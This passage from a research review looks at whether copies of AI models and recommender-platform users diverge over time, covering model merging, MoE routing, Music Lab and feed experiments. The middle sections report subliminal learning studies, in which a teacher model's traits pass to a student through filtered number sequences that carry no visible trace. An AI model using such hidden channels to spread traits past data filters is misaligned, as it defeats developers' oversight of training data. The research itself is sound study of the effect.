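A similar loop can operate within a single model. In a mixture of experts, some layers contain several parallel parts, called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token to one or a few of them. Only the chosen experts learn from that token. If an expert handles computer code slightly better than the others, the router learns to send it more code, and the expert improves further.

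This resembles the sorting of users between models, where identical copies are unstable if each could serve some users better by specialising. But experts usually begin untrained, and one that gains an early lead may be better at everything. The router could then send it nearly all the data, leaving the others too little to improve, and the experts would not divide the work between them.

Developers therefore often add a load-balancing penalty to the training objective. A simplified version for N experts is

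$$L = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i^2,$$

where $f_i$ is the share of tokens that expert i receives. With two experts, L is 2 if one receives everything and 1 if each receives half. The penalty depends only on how much each expert gets, so it is equally low whether both experts handle a mixture of everything or one handles all the prose and the other an equal amount of code.

Balance and specialisation can conflict, however. If 80% of the tokens are prose and 20% are code, two fully specialised experts have a penalty of 2 × (0.8² + 0.2²) = 1.36. Reducing this to 1 would require each expert to receive half the tokens, which would make the code expert's data 60% prose. With five experts, four could share the prose and one could handle the code, so each would receive a fifth of the tokens without any loss of specialisation. The number of experts can therefore affect whether a rare kind of text gets its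 own expert.

Routing also preserves the abilities of models that specialised separately. Gilestro trained three specialists from one 7-billion-parameter base model, one each for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. On hard problems, sending each question to the right specialist gave 50% accuracy, while averaging the specialists' weights gave 41%, no better than the best specialist alone. On easy problems, the two methods did equally well because the averaged model was already almost perfect on most of them.

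The routing in this test followed the specialists' known training and didn't affect what they learned next. The test therefore measured the value of keeping specialists intact, but it didn't include the feedback that would create them.

### When copies can no longer merge

Averaging the weights of two or more models, known as merging, can also reunite lineages. It worked well in some of Gilestro's tests. On easier problems, merges of three specialists based on a model with 0.5 billion parameters were right 65% of the time, compared with 59% for the best specialist.

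Two models can behave the same way and still fail to merge. The internal units of a network have no fixed order, so one copy may detect a curved line with its 12th unit and another with its 340th. Averaging their weights position by position then mixes unrelated functions. Renumbering and rescaling one network's units to match the other's can correct this without changing what either network does.

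Gilestro used such an alignment to separate two possible obstacles to merging in small image classifiers. The merging barrier measures how much higher the averaged network's error is than that of the originals. Alignment reduced this barrier from 0.04 to 0.001 when two networks had learned the same task from different random starts, but barely changed it, from 0.502 to 0.497, when they had learned contradictory labels for the same images.

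The averaged network's accuracy fell from 97% to 3% as the share of classes with contradictory labels rose from 0% to 100%. The alignment method may have missed better ways of matching the networks, so the barrier that would remain under the best possible alignment is at most 0.497.

Long separation alone did not cause a barrier. In another test, Gilestro split the image classes between two copies and trained them separately for up to 6.4 times as long as the original network. Each copy forgot the classes it was no longer trained on, and its overall accuracy was only about 50%. But the average of the two copies was 95.5% accurate, and no barrier remained after alignment.

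By many measures of behaviour, these two copies would count as a split, because they gave very different answers. But each had kept what the other had lost, and neither had learned anything that contradicted the other's knowledge. Differences in behaviour therefore don't show whether lineages can be combined.

Language models gave similar results. Gilestro taught two specialists opposite conventions for answering the same class of questions. For example, when asked to "sort this list", one would sort in ascending order and the other in descending order. In three runs with full conflict, a model merged from the two scored 2%, 12% and 16% on these questions, while each parent scored 23% to 25%. Specialists with unrelated skills, however, merged better after longer training: the merged model's accuracy rose from 76% after one pass through the data to 95% after 12. Gilestro notes that two other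 studies found instead that longer training makes specialists harder to merge.

Contradiction limits what any single model can do. Suppose two parents contradict each other on a fraction c of questions, and a test gives equal weight to both parents' conventions. On each of those questions a single answer can match at most one parent, so no model can score above

$$1 - \frac{c}{2}.$$

If the parents disagree on everything, a merged model can score at most 50%. But it could still do as well as one parent by adopting that parent's convention throughout. The merged language models did worse than either parent, so averaging caused more damage than the contradiction made unavoidable. Opposite changes to the same weights may have largely cancelled out.

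### Six generations of merging

Gilestro then followed three lineages of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model over six generations. In each generation, every lineage learned one new skill from a public dataset, such as answering science questions or working out what a pronoun refers to. The lineages learned the same six skills in different orders. Each generation kept the previous one's learned changes and trained on 150 examples of earlier skills. The table shows accuracy on all six skills at the end, averaged over three runs.

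| Rule for merging | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 80% |
| Merge only if the result scores better than the unmerged model | 79% |
| Merge through the second generation, then stop | 79% |
| Merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 66% |
| Merge with another lineage in every generation | 27% |

The lineages that had to merge with each other kept up with the unmerged ones for three generations, then fell from 65% to 27%. The decline began as partners had fewer new skills to add and more conflicting habits. For a choice between two options, one dataset required "yes/no" and another required "1/2". An ancestor was a safer partner because it shared all the conventions its descendant had learned by then.

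A further experiment suggests that the conflicting conventions did not cause the collapse. Gilestro taught the conflicting pair of skills to some populations in the first two generations and to others in the last two. With forced merging, accuracy collapsed in both cases. In the populations taught the pair late, the collapse began in the fourth generation, before the conflicting skills were introduced.

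Merging can therefore be harmful for reasons other than contradictory conventions. Gilestro suggests that these conventions determine how much damage each merge does, while something that increases over the generations determines when the lineages can no longer repair it. That could be the number of skills or the amount of accumulated training, which increased together in every run. Long separation did no harm in the earlier tests, but those involved only one merge, and repeated averaging may do more damage.

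Forced merging repeatedly mixed the lineages' weights, so they lost their abilities while remaining closely connected. This collapse therefore also wasn't a split. The populations that never merged stayed separate and kept their skills. Averaging copies on a fixed schedule to prevent them from diverging might therefore do more damage than the divergence would.

### Predicting a failed merge

Asking two models the same questions gives some warning that they will merge badly. Gilestro tested 39 pairs of specialists. Some pairs had contradictory conventions, some had longer separate training, and some had shared training data but no conflict. Gilestro recorded how often each pair gave different answers, then merged the two models and measured how much accuracy was lost compared with using the right specialist for each task.

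Disagreement before the merge had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the damage afterwards. It is useful as a warning but predicts the damage only roughly, accounting for about a fifth of the variation in the rankings. Counting only confident disagreements, which should exclude cases where one model was guessing, raised the correlation only to 0.46.

The distance between the models' weights had no detectable relationship with the damage. The similarity in direction of their weight changes initially had a correlation of 0.60 with the damage, but this fell to 0.03 when Gilestro added pairs that had trained on the same questions without conflicting. In the first set, contradictory specialists had also shared training questions, so the measure had been detecting the shared data. With only 39 pairs, the differences between the six measures tested were not individually significant.

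Gilestro tested conflict by deliberately building contradictions into the training data. Copies that were only trained separately did not become incompatible. Drift and selection could in principle produce such contradictions. Two copies would acquire contradictory conventions if they settled by chance on different positions for comments in code, or if their users rewarded opposite styles. A direct test would run these feedback loops until the copies' conventions conflict, then try to merge the copies.

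### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Exchanging data can also transfer traits that nobody intended to share. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They removed any output that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a "student" copy of the same base model on the rest. The student became much more likely to name the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

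Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when the teacher and student shared a base model, and they offered a mathematical explanation. If two models start with the same weights, a small training step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's, on any data, also tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's. The student can therefore pick up traits of the teacher's that have nothing to do with the data.

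*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes how this transfer works. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. The student can reproduce those numbers by learning a similar shift, which also changes its preferences. Part of this direction is specific to each model, which would explain why transfer between different models is weaker.

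Such transfer would make a split less likely. If the bank's and the studio's copies trained on some of each other's output, they might pick up each other's habits even if a filter had removed every visible trace of those habits. Copies of different base models would influence each other less in this hidden way, so exchanging data might do less to keep them alike.

### An artefact of the training method?

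Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, challenged the importance of the effect. LoRA is a common, inexpensive way to adapt a model. It leaves the original weights W unchanged and adds a correction, so that

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

B and A are two small matrices, α scales the correction, and the rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can have. Full finetuning changes all the weights and has no such limit.

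In these tests, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks. A preference for cats passed most strongly at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, while neither passed under full finetuning. The effect also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request. A rank-8 student trained and tested with a prompt that identified it as ChatGPT named the wolf in 98% of its answers. When tested without a system prompt, the same student named the wolf in 13% of its answers, close to the 9% before training.

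Later experiments contradict the claim that the effect depends on LoRA. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that the apparent peak at intermediate ranks came from using the same learning rate (the size of each training step) at every rank, although the lowest ranks need larger steps. With a suitable learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily towards rank 256.

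The amount of data also mattered. With 25,800 examples from a teacher model that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named the cat its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully finetuned student did so only 3% of the time. With 500,000 distinct examples, full finetuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a set of 10,000 examples 40 times did not have the same effect at higher ranks.

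Feng and colleagues suggest that the teacher's preference is a simple way to explain a large set of its outputs. A model with little data and many adjustable weights can memorise the examples instead. Restricting how its weights can change or giving it more examples makes memorisation harder. Penalties for large weight changes also strengthened the transfer in students with high ranks, though developers might expect such penalties to prevent unintended changes.

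They chose the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer while keeping the student's text coherent, so transfer may be weaker in typical training. They also trained and tested students with the same system prompt, so their results don't contradict Nief and colleagues' finding that the effect can vanish when the prompt changes.

That finding suggests another kind of division, in which identical weights behave differently under different prompts. A student trained on another model's output might show the teacher's habit under one company's system prompt and hardly at all under another's. Comparing lineages therefore requires testing them under the same system prompts, preferably several.

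*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) provides further evidence that low rank isn't essential. Its students were based on Qwen3-VL and trained on 100,000 number sequences. Training raised the log-probability of answers that showed the teacher's trait almost as much at rank 256 as at rank 8. Fully finetuned students whose teacher loved cats also generated more cats than the original model.

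### Transfer between different models

The claim that teacher and student must share a base model has also turned out to be too strong. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared small models that differed in their initial weights, the order of their training data, or both. They counted how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any comparison student did, where the comparison students' teachers had no such preference. The last column shows the median increase among the students that met this test.

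| Relationship between teacher and student | Successful students | Median increase in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer does not require any of these shared features, but it is usually much weaker without them. Exceptions included an increase of 61 points between two models with different initial weights and data order. Many of the largest increases between different models came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. Transfer could also be much stronger in one direction than the other, so two models in an exchange may not influence each other equally.

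Part of the signal was in how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random at the same frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same model in one family of models but only 5% to 36% in another, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt seems to matter more in some models.

Skills can also pass between copies in this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes an experiment in which a student model trained on a teacher's answers to ordinary questions. The teacher had learned to count letters, and both had the same base model. In one version, the student's accuracy at counting letters rose by 32.5 percentage points to 59.8%. A student based on a different model, Nemotron, reached only 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a Nemotron student whose teacher had no special training. Nemotron reached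 80.9% when it was trained on the skill directly, so the difficulty of the task does not explain why the skill failed to transfer.

Preferences pass more easily between different models when students receive more than the teacher's text. Tang and colleagues also had students write their own text and learn from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible next token. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The teacher's probabilities cover animal names even where the text mentions no animal. In another version of this training, students learned only from the teacher's most likely tokens. When the researchers removed animal names from those tokens, almost none of the preference passed from a 160-million-parameter model to a 410-million-parameter one.

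All of these experiments involve a single transfer from teacher to student, whereas a feedback loop would repeat it. Repetition could spread a trait through sibling copies, or weaken it if each transfer loses part of the signal. The outcome could depend on how much data the copies exchange and on whether their users reward or reject the trait when they notice it.

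## Studies of people using recommender systems

In the mathematical models, a few early choices can lead to different favourites on two copies of the same platform. Testing this on people requires several copies of one market that develop independently. Salganik, Dodds and Watts created such copies for *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), using a website called Music Lab where 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

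### Eight histories of one music market

The website randomly sent 80% of visitors to one of eight "worlds". Visitors saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song, but nothing about the other seven. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. The remaining 20% of visitors saw no download counts.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 7,149 people over 69 days and then with 7,192 people over 83 days. Each world had about 700 visitors in both runs. In the first run, the songs appeared in random order next to their download counts. In the second, the website listed them from most to least downloaded, so the list worked like a very simple recommender. The list affected what people downloaded, and their downloads determined the list the next visitor saw.

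Visitors tended to listen to songs that were already popular, especially in the second run, which listed songs in order of popularity. They had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song in the first run and almost a 50% chance in the second. For a song of middling popularity, the chance fell from 7% to 5%.

Salganik and colleagues measured how far the worlds diverged by comparing each song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds. Two groups of 700 people would differ somewhat even if nobody saw what others downloaded, so the researchers also compared random halves of the group that saw no counts. In both runs, the worlds differed significantly more than these halves did. Sorting the songs by popularity increased the divergence by about 50%, but this increase was not quite statistically significant (p was about 0.06).

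A song's popularity among people who saw no counts was the measure of its appeal. The most appealing songs never did very badly and the least appealing never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling appeal varied most in rank between worlds. This fits the theory that luck matters most when alternatives are closely matched.

Averaging across worlds hides the divergence between them. In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) report that the songs' average ranks across the eight worlds had a correlation of 0.93 between the two runs. Someone who saw only those averages would conclude that success was highly predictable. Looking at a single world also hides the divergence, and an observer could easily conclude that its hits had deserved to win.

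The differences between worlds levelled off before each run ended, as they do in a Pólya urn. But the researchers did not test whether the worlds would stay different after a disturbance, such as an exchange of visitors. The experiment also could not show whether tastes changed, because each person could take part only once, and the median visitor listened to one song and downloaded none. Groups can therefore come to make different choices without any individual's taste changing.

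Salganik and Watts later repeated the version with sorted songs. Their 2,930 participants were older and more international than before, and were split between two worlds and a group that saw no counts. Hits were about as dominant as before, but the two worlds seemed to diverge less, possibly because people in them listened to an average of 7.2 songs, compared with 3.5 in the earlier run, so appealing songs were less likely to go unnoticed. Two worlds allow only one comparison, so this is weak evidence that wider sampling keeps groups from diverging.

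### Logs of what people consume

Most of the long-run evidence comes from the logs of real platforms, each of which has only one history. Nguyen (2014) describes an early study of MovieLens, a website that recommends films based on users' ratings. The researchers ignored each user's first 15 ratings and those from the following three months, then divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten. They used descriptive tags to measure how similar the films in each block were.

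Over time, the films recommended to users and the films they rated both became less varied. But users who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks narrowed less than users who never took any. Nguyen concludes that people naturally narrow their consumption as their preferences develop, and that a recommender can slow this. Users chose whether to take recommendations, so another explanation is that those who did were more curious to begin with.

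In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar simulated users whose consumption narrowed even without recommendations. Recommendations reduced the narrowing of each user's consumption but made users more alike. Pedreschi and colleagues cite a study of a music service in which people who saw recommendations bought more, and their purchases became more similar. In both cases, recommendations worked against a split between users.

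Comparing heavy and light users of recommendations at a single moment can also mislead. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) used Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening data to simulate users and a recommender periodically retrained on their choices. In some cases, stronger recommendations initially made people's consumption more varied. But once this feedback loop was running, each person's variety fell steadily, no matter how often people accepted recommendations. The overlap between users' choices kept growing in the Amazon simulation but hardly changed in the Last.fm one.

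Other studies of real consumption do not show a steady narrowing:

- On the book site Goodreads, the concentration of readers on popular books stayed roughly stable, especially after 2012, according to *User and Recommender Behavior Over Time* (2025).
- TikTok users who donated their viewing histories spent much of their time on a few clusters of videos over short periods. But *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) found that these clusters changed, so people saw a much broader range of topics in the long run.
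- Viewers of a web television service watched a limited range of content individually, but *Influence of Selective Exposure to Viewing Contents Diversity* (2018) found that consumption grew more diverse overall.

The TikTok result is a good reason not to treat a narrow feed as a lasting split, since two people might watch completely different videos this week and swap topics next month. The same study found that recommended videos had fewer likes the longer users spent on the platform, which suggests that TikTok was finding more specialised content for them. A feed can therefore become more personal while its topics keep changing.

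The Goodreads measure has a different weakness, because concentration on popular books can stay the same whether readers move apart or together. Suppose half the readers read only romance and half read only crime. If they all start reading equal amounts of both, the two groups have merged, but each book can keep the same number of readers, leaving the concentration unchanged.

Watching less can also look like narrowing in measures of variety. *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) followed short-video users for seven days and compared the range of categories each user had seen with the median for all users. By this measure, "filter bubbles" became more common among people who watched fewer than three videos a day but stayed stable among more active users. The less active users may have fallen below the median because others explored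 more categories, not because their own viewing narrowed.

### Audits with automated accounts

Logs reflect both what users chose and what the recommender showed them. An audit separates the two with automated accounts whose behaviour the researchers control. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), the researchers searched TikTok for a topic and watched the first 25 videos. Then they went through 200 recommended videos, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. They did this five times for each of three topics. For comparison, they ran another account that skipped every video.

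In later phases, the accounts signalled that they were not interested in the topic, then stopped sending that signal. Counting the videos on the topic in each phase shows whether it disappears from a feed and later comes back.

Real viewers are less consistent, so *PersonaAct* (2026) trained agents to imitate the viewing habits of particular kinds of users. On the Chinese video platform Bilibili, recommendations to new accounts became less diverse as the agents kept watching. The study also tested how easily agents could escape an established range of content on Bilibili, Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and Kuaishou, which is similar to the disturbance test for a split. The result depended on both the platform and the user's habits, so there may be no single answer to whether recommendation feeds trap people.

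Audit results can also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits and found that many results were hard to reproduce. In the new tests, watching a video affected later recommendations more than following its creator did, and liking random videos led TikTok to recommend a wider range of topics. But the test accounts used TikTok in a web browser, where the recommender may ignore some actions that it uses in the app.

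For YouTube, the evidence points mainly to users' own interests as the source of any polarisation. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier studies of YouTube and Google's search engine found little evidence of filter bubbles. Pedreschi and colleagues cite a study that found YouTube's recommendations could contribute to political polarisation, but mainly by responding to users' existing preferences.

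Audits that use automated accounts can measure how a feed responds to behaviour, but not how it changes users' tastes, because the accounts have none. Experiments on people can measure this other half of the feedback loop.

### Experiments that change people's feeds

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the switch changed how much political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. Other studies of Meta's platforms also found no effect on attitudes, even though people saw a lot of content from like-minded sources.

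Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching an algorithm off might not undo its earlier effects. They tested this with 4,965 active US users of X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. Of the people who entered the study, 76% were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% were using the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

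The table shows the average effects in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals where the algorithm had an effect. The middle column compares people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed with those who stayed on the chronological feed. The last column compares people who switched the other way with those who stayed on the algorithmic feed.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
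|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects. Switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on a combined index of political opinions, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. About 85% of participants said they had mostly kept to their assigned feed. The analysis grouped everyone by assigned feed, whether or not they kept to it, so the effects on people who did were probably slightly larger.

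The algorithm promoted conservative posts and gave less prominence to traditional media. It also led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching the algorithm off. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so it can preserve an algorithm's earlier influence. This would explain why the Meta experiment found no effect on attitudes, though another possible explanation is that Meta's algorithm had little effect on them to begin with.

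The asymmetry is less certain than it appears in the table, because the two columns describe different people. Those who used the chronological feed before the study had switched from the default, and may have reacted differently for other reasons. Both estimated effects also have large margins of error. A rough calculation from the raw figures suggests that the effects really differ for policy priorities and views of Zelensky, but the difference for the Trump investigations could be due to chance.

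The experiment found a shift in opinion but no clear sign of a split. An algorithm can change a population's opinions without dividing it if it moves most people in the same direction. Neither switch had a significant effect on party identification or on affective polarisation, which is the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties. However, the effect on views of the Trump investigations was concentrated among his more loyal supporters, which could move them further from everyone else.

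Another independent experiment on X did change affective polarisation. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the researchers used a browser extension to move posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party up or down the algorithmic feed. That experiment changed the position of one kind of content, while Gauthier and colleagues compared two complete feeds. Some posts in a feed may make people more hostile while others counteract this, so the effect of the whole feed can be close to zero even when some of its parts have an effect.

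### Language models as stand-in users

Experiments on real platforms are expensive and raise ethical problems, so some researchers use language models to simulate users. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (October 2026), 100 of these simulated users had opinions about remote work on a scale from −1 to 1. At each of 200 steps, one agent wrote a post, and every agent that read it gave an updated opinion.

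The researchers tried two kinds of recommendation. One added 200 permanent connections between agents before the simulation began. The other showed each post to four additional agents. Both kinds selected agents with shared connections, and some versions also took their opinions into account.

Without recommendations, the variance of opinions ended at 0.64. Over ten runs, recommendations increased it by between 0.05 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.095) and 0.12 (0.044 to 0.206), depending on the version. Agents also read more posts with recommendations. When the researchers stopped each run after the same number of readings, the increases shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08, so some of the effect came from the amount of reading.

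The agents also reacted to tone. When the researchers added a dismissive sentence to a post, agents who disagreed with the post moved only 0.06 towards the writer's opinion on average, compared with 0.23 for the polite version. But the models also have their own biases. On average, one model made opinions slightly more negative and another made them slightly more positive.

The simulated agents responded to 27% to 40% of posts from the other side by moving further towards their own, depending on the model. In the theory of recommendations, this reaction largely determines whether a population splits into opposite camps. If people react this way less often than the agents do, the simulation will exaggerate polarisation.

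Running the simulation more times cannot show whether its result holds for people. The confidence intervals describe how much the result varies between runs with the same language model, and a model that misrepresents people will do so in every run. The simulation also does not test a slow feedback loop, because the average agent wrote only two posts, no agent remembered earlier posts, and the recommender used a fixed scoring rule without retraining. Such simulations can help researchers find out which assumptions matter, but testing whether those assumptions are true requires studies of people.

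### Why a short trial can miss a slow loop

Suppose a feedback loop widens the gap between two groups' opinions by 1% a week. If the gap starts at 0.2 standard deviations, it grows by only about 0.014 in seven weeks. The X experiment could not have detected a change that small, because its margins of error were roughly 0.07 to 0.11. But at that rate, the gap would be 13 times as wide after five years.

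Philine Widmer, who worked on the X experiment, told the news site PsyPost that the effects on political opinions were small by the usual standards, but that they appeared after only seven weeks, while people have used algorithmic feeds for years. The University of St.Gallen, where her colleague Roland Hodler works, suggests that party identity may take much longer to change than opinions about current issues.

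But a seven-week result is weak evidence of what happens over five years. If the effect of 0.12 standard deviations kept growing at the same rate, it would reach about 4.5, which is implausibly large. It could also stay at 0.12, or fade once the novelty wears off. The experiment is compatible with all three.

These experiments are limited by their scale as well as their duration. When a few thousand people change their feeds, creators still respond to everyone else, and the platform's model still learns mostly from other users. The theory concerns what happens when a whole platform uses a recommender and everyone adapts to it. The control group also uses a platform that the recommendation algorithm has influenced for years.

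Some effects of a recommender system depend on how many people use it. Pedreschi and colleagues cite a simulation in which navigation apps increased travel times and carbon emissions once enough drivers used them. An experiment that gave the app to a few random drivers could miss this, because those drivers might save time on roads that were still empty. Similarly, a trial that changes a few people's feeds can find no effect even if changing everyone's would have a large one.

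### What would count against a slow loop

People could use these arguments to explain away any trial that finds no effect, which is a serious weakness in the theory. Anyone who would dismiss a negative result because seven weeks is too short should not count a positive result after seven weeks as evidence of a loop.

Suppose someone considers a fast loop, a slow loop and no loop equally likely. A trial would detect a fast loop 90% of the time. In the other two cases, it would show an apparent effect only 5% of the time, by chance. If the trial shows no effect, the probability of a fast loop falls from 33% to 5%, and the other two probabilities rise to 47.5% each. A slow loop is still no more likely than no loop.

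To gain support, the theory has to predict how fast a split should develop. A loop that widens gaps 13-fold in five years should be visible in a decade of records that measure the distance between groups. The long-run data from Goodreads and TikTok are evidence against a steady, universal narrowing of what people consume. They are weaker evidence against a split, because they do not measure whether groups of users are moving apart.

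Shorter experiments can test individual steps of a loop. In *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use*, Ge, Hua and colleagues (2026) propose that some people struggle to stop watching short videos because repeated viewing can narrow the feed, and the narrower feed encourages more habitual viewing. They predict that a person's feed should narrow before their habits strengthen, and that adding varied videos should weaken this cycle. It would count against their account if habits developed just as quickly when researchers added such videos.

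Experiments could also randomise whole communities instead of individual feeds. Music Lab needed only about 700 people per world. A platform could keep similar communities apart for a year, retraining a separate model for each community in one group and having the rest share one model. If the communities with separate models diverged no more than those with a shared model, it would be very hard to defend the claim that the feedback loop divides communities within a year.

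## Observations of language models in use

Commercial language models, like recommender platforms, have only one history, but researchers can ask many models the same questions and compare the answers. Most of these comparisons involve models that different companies built separately, not copies of one system, but the results can still show whether models are becoming more or less similar.

### Similar answers to open questions

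The best-known evidence that language models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected about 26,000 real requests that have many good answers, such as writing a motto, and gave 100 of them to more than 70 language models. Each of the 25 models they describe in detail answered each of the 100 requests 50 times. The researchers converted the answers into lists of numbers and measured how similar these were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers from the whole collection.

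Random pairs are a poor comparison, because answers to the same request share a topic and often a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river or to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs from the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so sharing a request doesn't explain all of their similarity. But the lowest average similarities between different models are about as high as those expected for answers with different ideas.

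Jiang and colleagues reported that language models' metaphors about time formed two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues got clearer evidence by labelling the content of 2,150 answers that the original team had shared. They found that 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. One metaphor was therefore dominant across the models, though time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested on newer models.

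*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided the problem of measuring similarity by asking for single words. It put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, usually eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named. When the request was for any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

People also have favourites, but weaker ones. For 20 categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with the first example each person gave in an earlier study. The most common answer accounted for 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's. The people were American students around 2004, and a broader group would probably have varied more. One exception was "country", where 66% of the students named the United States, while the models hardly ever did.

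Instructions can also make people more alike, so *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) used passages that people had highlighted for their own purposes. On a typical web page of 70 sentences, two readers who each marked 14 had 4.1 in common. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 8.7 in common when they picked the 14 most important sentences. Much of this overlap came from the position and length of the sentences. After correcting for that, the typical pair among 18 models still agreed 2.3 times as much as two readers did. However, the study used each model's top choices but a random selection of each reader's marks. Treating both the same way roughly halved the gap between the readers and the two leading models.

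### Growing alike in content, apart in form

Models can be alike because they are converging or because they started out alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When the models had to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance between models from different providers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. Both trends were downward in all 1,000 repetitions of the analysis with different selections of models.

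Patel and colleagues collected one answer from each model to each request, so they could measure the distance between models but not the spread within each one. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. They took one model per year from 2024 to 2026 from each of five open families (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite) and collected at least 30 answers from each model to each of 279 requests.

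The spread within models changed significantly on 22 of 25 measures and shrank on 17 of them. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 measures and grew on 14. The table shows some of the changes in distance between models.

| Measure | Change from 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning, from lists of numbers | −10% |
| Information, matched sentence by sentence | +10% |
| Use of lists | −40% |
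| Length of answers | +32% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78% |
| Closing phrases | +169% |

The two measures of meaning moved in opposite directions. Patel and colleagues used a measure like the one in the first row, which mainly detects whether two texts are about the same subject. In a test with 90 pairs of answers, the sentence-by-sentence measure matched people's judgements of similar meaning better than the other measure did, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.42. So models' answers may increasingly share themes but differ in their details.

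The separation between models is clearest in the form of their answers. Across 18 models, one answer used headings and the other did not in 8% of pairs from the same model and 40% of pairs from different models, which corresponds to a fixation index of about 80%. Several measures therefore show the combination expected from a split, but only five model families contributed to the trend over time. The significance tests account for variation between requests, but not for the possibility that five other families would behave differently.

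Newer models also agree more with one another about what matters in a text. In the highlighting study, agreement beyond what position and length explain was 0.056 for two models from 2024 and 0.178 for two from 2026, compared with 0.040 for two readers. Models' agreement with readers also rose, but only to about the level of agreement between readers. Nakayashiki and Watanabe could not separate the effect of a model's age from that of its size.

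The one-word census gives a more mixed picture. Parikh scored each answer as

$$s(a) = -\log_2 p(a),$$

where p(a) is roughly the share of the other models' answers that match it. Each extra bit means that an answer is half as common elsewhere. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol, the average score fell from 2.06 to 1.24, which means the answers became more conventional. Gemini, Grok and Qwen moved the same way. Claude fell from 2.29 to a low of 1.00 with Opus 4.5, but some later models scored much higher, including Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98. Once Parikh compared only models of the same tier, such as small models with small ones, there was no significant overall trend.

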